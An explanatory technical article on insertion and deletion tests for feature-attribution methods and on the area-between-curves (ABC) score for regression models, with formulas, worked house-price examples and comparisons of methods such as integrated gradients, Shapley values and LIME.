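# Insertion and deletion tests for feature attributions, and the area-between-curves (ABC) score

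## Feature attributions and why they are tested by changing inputs

A feature attribution divides the credit for a single prediction among a machine-learning model's input features by assigning each feature a number. There are dozens of ways to compute attributions, and their results often disagree. Insertion and deletion tests are one way to check them. The tester goes through the features in the order the attribution ranks them, replaces their values one at a time with values from another point, and records the model's output after each replacement. If the ranking is good, the output should move quickly in the expected direction.

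Most of the early work tested image classifiers. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) extended the tests to models that predict a quantity such as a price. They proposed scoring each curve by its area above or below the straight line joining its two ends, which they call the "area between the curves" (ABC).

### What an attribution states

Take an invented model that predicts the price of a house, in thousands of dollars, from its floor area, its age and whether it has a parking space:

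price = 40 + 2 × area − 2 × age + 25 × parking

The house whose price we want to explain is the target point x. To do so, we compare it with a second house, the reference point x′, which many papers call the baseline. A feature's attribution is the effect on the output of changing that feature from its target value to its reference value.

| Feature | Target x | Reference x′ | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
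| Floor area | 120 m² | 90 m² | −60 |
| Age | 30 years | 10 years | +40 |
| Parking space | no | yes | +25 |
| Predicted price | 220 | 225 | sum: +5 |

Many papers count from reference to target instead, which reverses the signs. In both cases the explanation is local, meaning that it compares this house with one particular reference house, and a different reference house would give different numbers. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, contrast this with global explanation, which identifies inputs typical of a high output but helps little with a particular case.

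In an image, the features are pixels, and the attribution is usually drawn as a heat map over the picture. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, describe a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a standard classifier, also detected a cow. Their heat map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They suspect that the training data contained few black sheep, the kind of fault people hope attributions will expose.

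### Why there is no answer key

Nobody would dispute the table for the linear house model, but attributions become harder to settle when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with target (1, 3) and reference (0, 0). The output falls from 1 to 0 between target and reference. Integrated gradients, the method the paper introduces, attributes the whole fall to the first input, because that input is the smaller one all along the straight path between the two points. The Shapley value, an older idea from game theory, attributes half to each input, because setting either one to zero is enough to bring the output to zero. The two methods disagree even though the model is fully known, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference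 for one of them "somewhat subjective".

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that asking which of two attributions is correct is usually an ill-posed question. Each method satisfies its own set of axioms, so choosing a method amounts to choosing axioms. Methods also disagree outside toy cases. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

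For images, the boxes that human annotators draw around objects are a flawed substitute for ground truth. Agreement with them measures how closely a heat map matches a person's judgment, but the network may rely on different parts of the image. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may label a picture "car" partly because of the road. An attribution that correctly marks the road would then score lower when compared with the box around the car.

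Insertion and deletion tests evaluate an attribution by running the model on altered inputs, which anyone with access to the model can do. This approach has a known weakness. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical evaluation they could think of could separate errors caused by the artificial data, a badly behaved model and a bad attribution method, so they turned to axioms. An insertion or deletion test checks whether the output moves as the ranking predicts when features change in that order, which is a narrower question than whether the attribution is true.

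### The methods under test

Six methods recur in the comparisons that later sections describe.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, use the plain gradient to rank pixels by the size of the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, taken at the image. One backward pass yields all the derivatives. The derivatives describe only the effect of very small changes, and they fall to zero wherever the output has levelled off.

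*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) discusses *input times gradient*, which multiplies each feature's value by the derivative of the output with respect to that feature. Apart from its sign, the product is a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the feature were set to zero.

*Integrated gradients.* This method adds up the gradient along the straight line between the two points instead of reading it at one end. With the sign convention of the table above, the attribution of feature j is

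$$A_j = (x'_j - x_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x + t(x'-x)\bigr)\,dt .$$

The attributions sum to f(x′) − f(x), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral. (Hama and colleagues print the formula without the factor in front of the integral, but completeness fails without it.)

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduces DeepLIFT. The method runs the network on an input and a baseline, measures how much each neuron's activation differs between them, and passes those differences back to the input features layer by layer. The features' contributions sum to the difference in output. Because DeepLIFT uses differences in activation instead of gradients, it can assign a nonzero contribution to a feature whose gradient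 is zero.

*Shapley values and Kernel SHAP.* The Shapley value of a feature is its effect on the output averaged over all orders in which one could switch the features. Write v(S) for the output at the hybrid point that has its values from x′ for the features in the set S and from x for the rest. With N the set of all n features,

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

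Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the output at all 2ⁿ hybrid points. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear regression to outputs at hybrid points, weighted so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values. When n is large, Kernel SHAP approximates these values using a sample of the hybrid points.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), creates many altered copies of the target by deleting words or greying out patches of an image. It then fits a simple linear model to the outputs for these copies, giving more weight to copies close to the target, and uses that model's coefficients as the attributions. The linear model keeps only a limited number of features, so the rest all get an attribution of zero and their order in a test is arbitrary.

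Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT take the reference point as an explicit argument. Kernel SHAP takes background data, which can be a single reference point, and uses it to fill in the features treated as absent. Input times gradient always uses the all-zero input as its reference, whether or not zero makes sense for the problem. Plain gradient uses no reference. LIME has no explicit reference either, but greying out a patch or removing a word serves the same purpose.

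This affects how well a method does when the test moves from x to a particular x′. In the house model the derivatives are +25 for parking, +2 for area and −2 for age, so when features are ranked by how much they should raise the price, the plain gradient puts parking first and age last. But switching age to its value in x′ raises the price most, by 40. The gradient describes the model perfectly here, but it contains no information on how far each feature will move or in which direction.

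### From region perturbation to deletion and insertion

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out the test for colour images, generalising earlier work that flipped single binary pixels. They divide the image into blocks of 9 × 9 pixels and rank the blocks by the heat map. Starting with the highest-ranked, they overwrite one block after another with uniform random noise and record the class score f each time. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k blocks, their measure is

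$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Bigl\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\bigr)\Bigr\rangle ,$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over images. AOPC is short for area over the perturbation curve, and a large value means that the score fell early. They chose noise because they wanted to call a region relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways hurts the prediction.

Samek and colleagues stopped after L = 100 steps, when noise covered 15.7% of the picture, because they cared only about the top of the ranking. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections and repeated the noise ten times. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the class score back through the network, did best on all three. Heat maps from the plain gradient did worst, and on one collection, SUN397, they did worse than blocks in random order. Samek and colleagues attributed this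 to the classifier, whose gradients were unreliable on SUN397 images because it had been trained on a different collection. Even so, the test showed that a published method can rank below chance, which looking at the heat maps could not have shown.

They named their order "most relevant first", or MoRF. The opposite order, "least relevant first" or LeRF, removes the least relevant features first, so a good ranking keeps the output high for as long as possible. According to a catalogue of explanation metrics from the German research centre DFKI, MoRF removal checks whether the top-ranked features are necessary to the prediction, and LeRF removal checks whether they are sufficient for it. The catalogue also points out that adding features to a blank input, most relevant first, is the same as running LeRF removal backwards. After k additions, the input contains the top k features, which are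 the ones LeRF removal would leave until last.

Petsiuk and colleagues gave the tests their present names. Their deletion test sets pixels to a constant value in most-relevant-first (MoRF) order, plots the class probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and takes the area under the curve (AUC), where lower is better. Their insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the true pixels in the same order, so a higher AUC is better. Both tests run until every pixel has changed, which Hama and colleagues consider an advantage over stopping at 100 blocks.

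The insertion test starts from a blurred image because restoring pixels on plain grey creates sharp edges, and the classifier may mistake an oval restored region for a balloon. Blurring makes such errors less likely. The deletion test uses plain grey instead because a good classifier can infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so the probability hardly drops. Because the blank images differ, the deletion and insertion curves for the same image are based on different hybrids, even when the order of one is reversed.

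On ImageNet with ResNet50, the RISE paper's own attribution method, also called RISE, scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME. RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and scores each pixel by the model's average output over the copies in which that pixel stayed visible. It hides pixels by dimming them towards zero, and the deletion test also sets pixels to zero, so this match probably helped RISE a little.

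Hama and colleagues, for example, ranked the pixels of an albatross photograph by integrated gradients and got a deletion AUC of 0.27. They interpret this to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier no longer recognizes the bird at all. That interpretation is exact only for a curve that stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0, and is a rough guide for a sloping curve.

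### What changes in regression

That reading depends on how image classifiers usually behave. The probability starts near 1 for the full picture, mostly falls as the picture is removed, and ends near 0 for the blank one. Hama and colleagues list several ways in which regression differs from this pattern, and all of them occur in the two-house example.

The curve can start and end far from zero. The two houses are priced at 220 and 225, so the curve starts at 220 and ends at 225 whatever order the features are switched in. Most of the area between the curve and zero would therefore be the same for every order, and comparing that area across pairs of houses would mainly show which houses are expensive. The ABC score removes this shared area by measuring from the straight line that joins the curve's endpoints.

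The curve may also rise and fall, even when nothing is wrong with the ranking, because some features push the price up and others push it down. Switching the features in the order that should raise the price fastest (age, then parking, then area) gives 220, 260, 285, 225. "Most relevant first" is then ambiguous, since a relevant feature could have a large effect in either direction. Hama and colleagues therefore sort features by their signed effect and trace two curves, one meant to raise the output as fast as possible and one meant to lower it as fast as possible.

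The input and the baseline it is compared with may both be real observations. A house with no floor area is hardly neutral in the way a black or blurred image is. In their study of house prices in Bangalore, Hama and colleagues pair each house with another from the data, and the attribution explains why the model prices the two differently.

Sometimes the model gives both houses the same price. If the second house were two and a half years older, the model would value both at 220, and the attributions would be −60, +35 and +25, which sum to zero. A measure based only on the total change in output would show no difference to explain, even though the price rises to 280 partway through changing the first house's features to the second's.

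## Building the two curves and computing the score

The ABC score turns those partway prices into two numbers, one for the curve meant to rise and one for the curve meant to fall. Computing them takes a model f, two points x and x′ with the same n features, and an attribution method to test. The features can be city names as well as floor areas, because a hybrid point only copies values from x and x′. The model's output can be a predicted quantity, a class probability, or the raw class score that a classifier converts into a probability.

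### The procedure

1. Choose the target x and the reference x′, and record f(x) and f(x′).
2. Compute an attribution for every feature, counting from x to x′. If the software counts from reference to target, reverse the signs.
3. Sort the features from the largest attribution to the smallest. This is the insertion order.
4. Form n + 1 hybrid points. Point 0 is x itself. Point j takes the first j features in the order from x′ and the rest from x, so point n is x′.
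5. Run the model on every point and add up the n + 1 outputs. The sum is the AUC.
6. Subtract the corresponding sum for the straight line between the first and last outputs, the AUL. The result is the insertion score, ABC.
7. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the order reversed, which is the deletion order, and call the sum AUC′. Subtract it from the AUL to get the deletion score, ABC′.

In symbols, with $\tilde{x}^{(j)}$ for point j on the insertion path and $\check{x}^{(j)}$ for point j on the deletion path,

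$$\text{AUC}=\sum_{j=0}^{n} f(\tilde{x}^{(j)}),\qquad \text{AUC}'=\sum_{j=0}^{n} f(\check{x}^{(j)}),\qquad \text{AUL}=\frac{n+1}{2}\bigl(f(x)+f(x')\bigr),$$

$$\text{ABC}=\text{AUC}-\text{AUL},\qquad \text{ABC}'=\text{AUL}-\text{AUC}'.$$

The formula for the AUL is short because the line moves from f(x) to f(x′) in n equal steps, so the average of its n + 1 heights is the midpoint of the two outputs. For deletion, the area under the curve is subtracted from the AUL, rather than the reverse, because a good deletion order keeps the curve low. A higher score is therefore better for both tests.

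The word "deletion" can mislead here, since both tests copy values from x′ into x. Hama and colleagues keep it by analogy with images. The deletion order first replaces the values that were making the output large, like blanking out the bird's face in a photograph of an albatross.

Step 3 needs a rule for ties. *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations* (Wang and Wang, 2024) puts the feature with the lower index first. Any fixed rule makes the score reproducible, but if a method produces many ties, as LIME does, its score then depends partly on the order of the columns in the data file. Averaging the score over a few random tie-breaks avoids this.

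The two curves share their endpoints, so each pair of points requires 2n runs of the model, in addition to the computation for the attributions. With the 38 features in the Bangalore housing study, that is 76 runs. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels requires about 100,000 runs if the pixels change one at a time, which is one reason to change them in blocks.

### A worked example

Hama and colleagues describe a three-feature model in terms of the effects of its features, leaving one number free. Setting that number to −1.5 and the output at the target to 10 gives these outputs for all eight hybrid points:

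| Features switched to x′ | Output |
|---|---|
| none (the target x) | 10 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 11 |
| 1 and 2 | 13.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 13 |
| all (the reference x′) | 14.5 |

Switching feature 3 always adds 1. Features 1 and 2 overlap, so switching feature 2 adds 2 if feature 1 still has its target value, but only 0.5 if feature 1 has already changed.

Suppose we are testing the Shapley value. Feature 2 comes before feature 1 in half of the orders and after it in the other half, so its Shapley value is the average of 2 and 0.5, which is 1.25. Similarly, feature 1 gets the average of 3 and 1.5, which is 2.25, and feature 3 gets 1. The three values add up to 4.5, the total change in the output. The insertion order is 1, 2, 3 and the deletion order is 3, 2, 1.

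| Number of features switched | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion curve (1, 2, 3) | 10 | 13 | 13.5 | 14.5 | AUC = 51 |
| Straight line | 10 | 11.5 | 13 | 14.5 | AUL = 49 |
| Deletion curve (3, 2, 1) | 10 | 11 | 13 | 14.5 | AUC′ = 48.5 |

So ABC = 51 − 49 = 2 and ABC′ = 49 − 48.5 = 0.5. Adding the gaps down the columns gives the same scores. The insertion curve is 1.5 above the line after one switch and 0.5 above it after two. The deletion curve is 0.5 below the line after one switch and touches it after two. The two scores differ because features 1 and 2 overlap, which the next section covers.

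Both areas are signed, so any stretch of curve on the wrong side of the line lowers the score. This helps catch mistakes in step 2. If someone forgets to reverse the signs, the two orders swap, so the insertion score becomes 48.5 − 49 = −0.5 and the deletion score becomes 49 − 51 = −2. When a normally reliable method scores below zero on both tests, its sign convention is the first thing to check.

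### Sums, trapezoids and endpoints

A sum of outputs is not quite the area that a plot of the curve would show. Joining the points with straight segments gives n trapezoids, and each trapezoid's area is the average of the two outputs on either side of it. Every interior output then counts once and the two end outputs count half, so

$$\text{trapezoid area}=\text{AUC}-\tfrac12\bigl(f(x)+f(x')\bigr).$$

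The true area under the straight line is (n/2)(f(x) + f(x′)), which is smaller than the AUL by the same amount, so the correction cancels and the score doesn't change. In the example, the trapezoids under the insertion curve add up to 38.75 and the area under the line is 36.75, so the difference is again 2.

Problems arise only when the two conventions are mixed. Library integration routines usually return the trapezoid area, and subtracting the AUL of 49 from it would give −10.25 instead of 2. Leaving the first output out of the AUC but not out of the AUL would give −8. As Hama and colleagues point out, dropping an endpoint from the sum does not change the difference between two orders, because every order starts at x and ends at x′. Such a mistake can therefore go unnoticed when methods are compared, even though it makes every individual score wrong.

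### What subtracting the line does

The AUL depends only on f(x), f(x′) and n, so for a given pair of points it is the same for every ranking. The difference between two methods' ABCs therefore equals the difference between their AUCs, and subtracting the line doesn't change which method does better. The same holds for averages, provided that both methods run on the same pairs.

Subtracting the line does make a single score easier to interpret. An AUC of 51 is hard to judge without knowing that the line scores 49, whereas an ABC of zero means that the curve is, on average, neither above nor below the line. This can happen because the ranking is poor or because all the features contribute equally. For example, if each of three features raised the output by 1.5 regardless of the others, every order would follow the line exactly, and even the best possible attribution would score zero.

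Subtracting the line also removes variation between pairs that has nothing to do with attributions. Add 100 to every output in the example and the AUC jumps from 51 to 451, while the ABC stays at 2. Without the subtraction, the spread of house prices would also give the average score a large standard error. (The standard error of the difference between two methods on the same pairs is unaffected, since the line drops out of the difference.)

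If two methods run on different pairs, perhaps because one of them crashed on some inputs, the line does affect the comparison. A method with an AUC of 450 on the more expensive version of the example looks far better than one with an AUC of 51 on the original, but its ABC is 1 and the other method's is 2. Even with ABC, the comparison is only rough, because one pair may offer more room for a high score than the other.

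The line corrects for the level of the outputs but not their scale. Doubling every output doubles the ABC, so pairs with large effects dominate an average. One remedy is to rescale each pair's outputs. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) test explanations of models that rate how well a picture matches a caption. They plot their curves on a scale where the original input is 100% and the fully masked input is 0%.

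This rescaling is sensible when masking everything reliably destroys the match, but it works badly in regression. The two houses from the first section, priced at 220 and 225, have an insertion ABC of 100, and dividing by the difference in price gives 20. If the second house were 2.4 years older, its price would fall to 220.2. The ABC would hardly change, at 95.2, but the rescaled score would rise to 476. When the two prices are equal, the rescaled score is undefined.

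### Units and the number of features

ABC has the same units as the model's output. The house prices are in thousands of dollars, so an ABC of 100 is $100,000 summed over the steps. Dividing by n gives about $33,000 per feature, which is the average height of the insertion curve above the line. Hama and colleagues describe ABC/n as dollars explained per feature. In their Bangalore study, the model's output is in units of ten million rupees, so an ABC of 0.5 would be five million rupees, or about 132,000 rupees for each of the 38 features.

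In their image tests, Petsiuk and colleagues plot the fraction of pixels on the horizontal axis, which therefore runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to n. Dividing the area by n has the same effect. This keeps scores from growing merely because a dataset has more columns, and it does not affect comparisons within one dataset, where n is constant.

Dividing by n does not correct for features that have the same value in both points. These count towards n, although switching them does nothing. Suppose the worked example had a fourth feature on which x and x′ agree. Its Shapley value is zero, so it comes last in the insertion order, and the curve becomes 10, 13, 13.5, 14.5, 14.5. The straight line now takes four steps to rise from 10 to 14.5, while the curve gets there after three. The ABC rises from 2 to 4.25, and ABC/n rises from 0.67 to 1.06, although neither the model nor the explanation has improved.

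In the Bangalore study, two houses had to differ in at least 12 features, so they could agree on as many as 26. These shared features don't distort a comparison of methods on the same pairs, but they make scores hard to compare between pairs. A tester could drop the shared features before comparing pairs, as long as this is done for every method.

### Reading the insertion curve backwards

The procedure above starts the insertion curve from x. In image classification, Petsiuk and colleagues start it from the reference, so readers who know that version may think the curve here is reversed.

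When x is the photograph and x′ is the blank image, an important pixel has a strongly negative attribution, because changing it to blank lowers the class probability. The insertion order puts the largest attributions first, so it blanks out the unimportant pixels (or those that count against the class) first and the important ones last. This is LeRF removal, and its curve read from right to left is the familiar insertion test. The deletion order blanks out the most important pixels first, which is MoRF removal, so its curve is the familiar deletion test without being reversed.

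Exchanging the roles of x and x′ reverses the curve. In the worked example, going from x′ to x flips the sign of every attribution, so the insertion order becomes 3, 2, 1. Switching feature 3 back first leaves features 1 and 2 at their x′ values and gives an output of 13.5. The full curve is 14.5, 13.5, 13, 10, which is the original four values in reverse, so the AUC, AUL and ABC are unchanged. The deletion score is unchanged for the same reason.

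An attribution method may not share this symmetry of the score. Shapley values and integrated gradients change sign when the two points swap places, so their scores are the same in both directions. The plain gradient uses the derivatives at whichever point is the target, so its ranking in one direction may not be the reverse of its ranking in the other. The two directions can then produce different scores.

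Wang and Wang prove that inserting the most relevant features first is equivalent to removing the least relevant first (LeRF), and that inserting the least relevant first is equivalent to removing the most relevant first. In each case, the two sums contain the same n + 1 outputs in opposite order.

The theorem assumes that both tests fill in missing features with the same reference values, a condition that Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) state explicitly in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. They record how similar the output is to the original output on a scale from 0 to 1, and for the deletion curve they record one minus that similarity. If both tests use the same replacement, the two areas add up to 1, so the second test adds no information. They note that researchers typically use different replacements, and they do too, with blur for insertion and zeros for deletion.

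Their identity also depends on the order of removal. The formula Møller and colleagues give for the deletion curve removes the least relevant features first, although their text describes the opposite. If deletion starts with the most relevant features, as in most image studies and the ABC′ score, neither area determines the other. In the worked example, the two curves then share only their endpoints, because the insertion curve otherwise uses the outputs for {1} and {1, 2}, while the deletion curve uses those for {3} and {2, 3}.

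A smaller problem is that Møller and colleagues sum from 1 to n, which leaves out one end of each curve and makes their identity wrong by 1/n of the difference between the two ends. This error is negligible for an image with 50,000 pixels, but with three features it is a third of the difference. Summing from 0 to n, as Hama and colleagues and Wang and Wang do, makes the two totals agree exactly.

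### The area between the two curves

Since insertion and deletion are separate measurements, a method can do well on one and badly on the other. Hama and colleagues suggest adding the two scores as a natural way to break the tie. The line then disappears:

$$\text{ABC}+\text{ABC}'=(\text{AUC}-\text{AUL})+(\text{AUL}-\text{AUC}')=\text{AUC}-\text{AUC}'.$$

The ABC score is the area between the insertion and deletion curves. In the example, it is 51 − 48.5 = 2.5, the sum of a gap of 2 after one switch and a gap of 0.5 after two. In the terms used for images, it is the area under the LeRF curve minus the area under the MoRF curve.

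For image heat maps, *Restricting the Flow* (2020) had proposed the same quantity, the area between the MoRF and LeRF curves, as a single score. The reason was that removing a tile of an image can disrupt a network even if the tile contained nothing meaningful, so a steep fall in the MoRF curve is weak evidence on its own. Wang and Wang also favour the difference, because removing an important feature should lower the output and keeping it should preserve the output.

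The sum averages zero when the order is random. Any order and its reverse are then equally likely, so AUC and AUC′ have the same average and their difference averages zero. This holds for any model, with or without interactions, but the insertion score alone does not average zero in general.

Papers use different names for this area and differ in how they divide the sum. Baniecki and colleagues call it the area between the insertion and deletion curves (AID) and don't divide the sum. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) averages the gap over the removal steps and calls it the area between perturbation curves (ABPC). *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method for Image Explanations* (2024) calls it symmetric relevance gain (SRG) and averages over ten images, from fully visible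 to fully hidden, so the divisor includes the starting image. It equates its two removal tests with the original insertion and deletion tests. The pixel order matches, but the replacement values don't, because it fills hidden pixels with the image's mean value in both tests.

| Score | Divide the summed gaps by | Value in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| ABC + ABC′ | 1 | 2.5 |
| AID, before any rescaling | 1 | 2.5 |
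| ABPC | n | 0.83 |
| SRG | n + 1 | 0.63 |

All four give the same ranking of methods on the same pair if the steps and replacement values are the same. They also avoid the endpoint problem because the gap between the curves is zero at both ends.

The match with ABC + ABC′ holds only when the ranking keeps the signs of the attributions. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which evaluates explanations of an image model on 1,000 held-out images, also uses LeRF minus MoRF, but it ranks pixels by the absolute value of their attributions. A pixel that is strong evidence against the predicted class therefore ranks as highly relevant, even though removing it raises the class score.

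In regression, ranking features by absolute size can reverse the sign of the score. The attributions in the two-house example (−60 for area, +40 for age and +25 for parking) are exactly right, and area ranks first by absolute size. The MoRF curve is 220, 160, 200, 225 and the LeRF curve is 220, 245, 285, 225, so the LeRF sum minus the MoRF sum is 170. Going from the second house to the first, area raises the price by 60 and again ranks first. The MoRF curve becomes 225, 285, 245, 220 and the LeRF curve becomes 225, 200, 160, 220, so the difference is −170. A perfect attribution therefore gets a high score in one direction and a very low one in the other. With signed ranking, the area between the curves is 200 in both directions.

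### Why the total change does not set the order

One way to choose the order is by which of the two points has the higher output. The image tests in effect do this, since insertion raises the output by going from the blank image to the photograph, and deletion goes the other way. A regression version would run an insertion test when f(x′) is above f(x) and a deletion test when it is below.

Hama and colleagues considered a convention of this kind and rejected it for two reasons. It leaves the test undefined when the two outputs are equal, and it treats a case where one output is just above the other as the opposite of a case where it is just below, even though the two cases are nearly identical.

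In the house example, the change would be abrupt. If the second house is 12.4 years old, its price is 220.2, slightly above the first house's 220. Under the rule, the tester runs an insertion test, and the curve climbs to 255.2 and then 280.2 before returning to 220.2. If the second house is 12.6 years old, its price is 219.8. The tester then runs a deletion test, and the curve drops to 160, rises to 185, and ends at 219.8. A difference of about ten weeks in the house's age would decide whether the tester sees the climb or the drop. If the tester runs both orders on every pair, they see both, and a small change in the second house changes each score only slightly.

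## What the score rewards, with and without interactions

In the worked example, the same ranking scored 2 on insertion and 0.5 on deletion. The scores differ because features 1 and 2 overlap. When each feature acts independently, the two scores are equal and have a simple formula.

### Additive models

A model is additive if its output is a constant plus a separate contribution from each feature:

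$$f(x)=f_\varnothing+\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j(x_j).$$

In an additive model, such as the house-price model, switching feature j changes the output by $f_j(x'_j)-f_j(x_j)$, whichever other features have already changed. Additive models don't have to be linear, since each $f_j$ can be any function of its own feature. Hama and colleagues note that additive models often predict nearly as well as more complicated ones.

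Number the features by their place in the insertion order. The effect of feature j enters the output at point j and stays there until point n, so the AUC counts it n − j + 1 times. The AUL counts every effect (n + 1)/2 times. Both count f(x) itself n + 1 times, so it cancels, and

$$\text{ABC}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl(\frac{n+1}{2}-j\Bigr)\bigl(f_j(x'_j)-f_j(x_j)\bigr).$$

With three features, the weights are 1, 0 and −1. In the house example, age comes first (+40), parking second (+25) and area last (−60), so the score is 1 × 40 + 0 × 25 + (−1) × (−60) = 100. With the 38 features of the Bangalore study, the weights run from 18.5 down to −18.5.

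To find the best order, look at two neighbouring features. If the one with the smaller effect comes first, swapping them raises the ABC by the difference between their effects. Repeating this until no such pair remains leaves the features sorted by decreasing $f_j(x'_j)-f_j(x_j)$, so that order scores highest. (Hama and colleagues print this difference with its sign reversed in the sentence after their formula. Sorting that way would give the lowest score.)

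Ranking two features in the wrong order lowers the score more when their effects differ greatly in size and they are far apart in the ranking. In the house model, putting parking ahead of age lowers the score by 15, while swapping age and area lowers it by 200.

The weights add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every feature's effect would not change the score. A high ABC requires effects that differ from one another and a ranking that sorts them correctly. Two houses with the same predicted price can therefore produce a high score. For example, effects of +35, +25 and −60 sum to zero, but the ABC is 95.

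For deletion, reversing the order moves the feature in place j to place n + 1 − j, which flips the sign of its weight. ABC′ measures the area below the line instead of above it, which flips the sign back, so the two scores are equal. In the house example, the deletion curve is 220, 160, 185, 225. This is the insertion curve rotated 180 degrees, and it also scores 100.

In an additive model, the best order is also best at every step. After k switches, the output is highest if those k features have the k largest effects, so the best set of k + 1 features always contains the best set of k. Møller and colleagues show that whenever the best sets nest like this, the order with the largest area also gives the best set of every size. A tester who cares only about the top five features and one who cares about the whole curve would then choose the same order.

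Even for a linear model, the best attribution method depends on the reference point. If feature $j$ has weight $w_j$, replacing its value $x_j$ with the reference value $x'_j$ changes the output by $w_j(x'_j-x_j)$. With an all-zero reference, this is $-w_jx_j$, which is input times gradient with its sign reversed. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that input times gradient, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion (which removes one feature at a time) all achieve the best deletion score in this case.

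Picard and colleagues also consider a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature instead of setting it to zero. The average effect of feature j is then $w_j/2$, so the plain gradient gives the right order as long as it keeps its sign. They find that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, perform best on this test. Whether features are set to zero or given noise, the methods that are best for deletion are also best for insertion.

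### Splitting the output into effects and interactions

Most models that need explaining are not additive. To see how overlap between features affects the score, write v(S) for the output after switching the features in the set S, as in the Shapley formula. The interaction between features 1 and 2 is then

$$\Delta_{12}=v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing).$$

In the worked example, the interaction is 13.5 − 13 − 12 + 10 = −1.5. Switching both features raises the output by 3.5, which is 1.5 less than the sum of their separate effects, 3 + 2 = 5.

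The same idea extends to a set u of any size through inclusion and exclusion, which means adding and subtracting the outputs for all its subsets with alternating signs:

$$\Delta_u=\sum_{S\subseteq u}(-1)^{|u|-|S|}\,v(S).$$

$\Delta_j$ is the effect of switching feature $j$ alone, and $\Delta_\emptyset$ is $f(x)$. The worked example has $\Delta_1=3$, $\Delta_2=2$, $\Delta_3=1$ and $\Delta_{12}=-1.5$, and all other interactions are zero.

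Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, call these quantities "interaction pots" and use them to explain the difference between two specific inputs. They describe a loan applicant with no checking account and a poor credit history. Changing both raises the applicant's score by more than the sum of the increases from changing each alone, and the pot is the excess. They also use the function x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂ + 1, with x₁ and x₂ both moving from 0 to 1. The output starts at 1, rises to 2 if either variable changes alone, and reaches 4 when both change, so the pot is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1.

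Adding the pieces back together recovers every output:

$$v(S)=\sum_{u\subseteq S}\Delta_u .$$

This follows from substituting the definition of $\Delta_u$ into the sum. Each output v(T) then appears, with a plus or minus sign, once for every set u that contains T and lies within S. If T is smaller than S, some feature i is in S but not in T, and these sets u form pairs that differ only in whether they include i. The two sets in each pair give v(T) opposite signs, so every v(T) with T smaller than S cancels, leaving only v(S).

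### The anchored decomposition

Mathematicians call this the anchored decomposition of a function, and here the anchor is the target x. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2019) describes it alongside the better-known analysis of variance (ANOVA). Both decompositions write a function of n inputs as a sum of 2ⁿ terms, one for each subset of the inputs. To isolate the effect of some inputs, ANOVA averages over all the others, which requires a probability distribution with independent inputs. The anchored decomposition instead holds the others at their anchor values.

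It therefore needs only a model that returns an output for every hybrid point, not a distribution. This suits a comparison between two particular houses, because the tester doesn't have to decide how common houses of each size and age are.

Each term in the decomposition is zero if any of its inputs still has its anchor value. *Constructive Approximation of High-Dimensional Functions with Small Efficient Dimension* (2024) states that no other decomposition of this kind has that property.

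*On decompositions of multivariate functions* (Kuo, Sloan and colleagues, 2010) proves that the decomposition also contains no unnecessary interactions. If f can be written without any term that uses features 1 and 2 together, then $\Delta_{12}$ is zero, and so is the interaction of every larger set containing both. A nonzero interaction therefore cannot be an artefact of how the model is written.

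Game theorists call the same quantities Harsanyi dividends. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) describes a set's dividend as the contribution that no smaller group within the set can account for. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the set's members. In the worked example, features 1 and 2 each receive half of −1.5, which gives the values of 2.25 and 1.25 found earlier.

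Belahcen and Mussard object that an equal split ignores which feature makes the interaction possible. On a German credit dataset, their alternative changes the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases. The ABC score depends only on when each interaction enters the curve and doesn't divide interactions between features.

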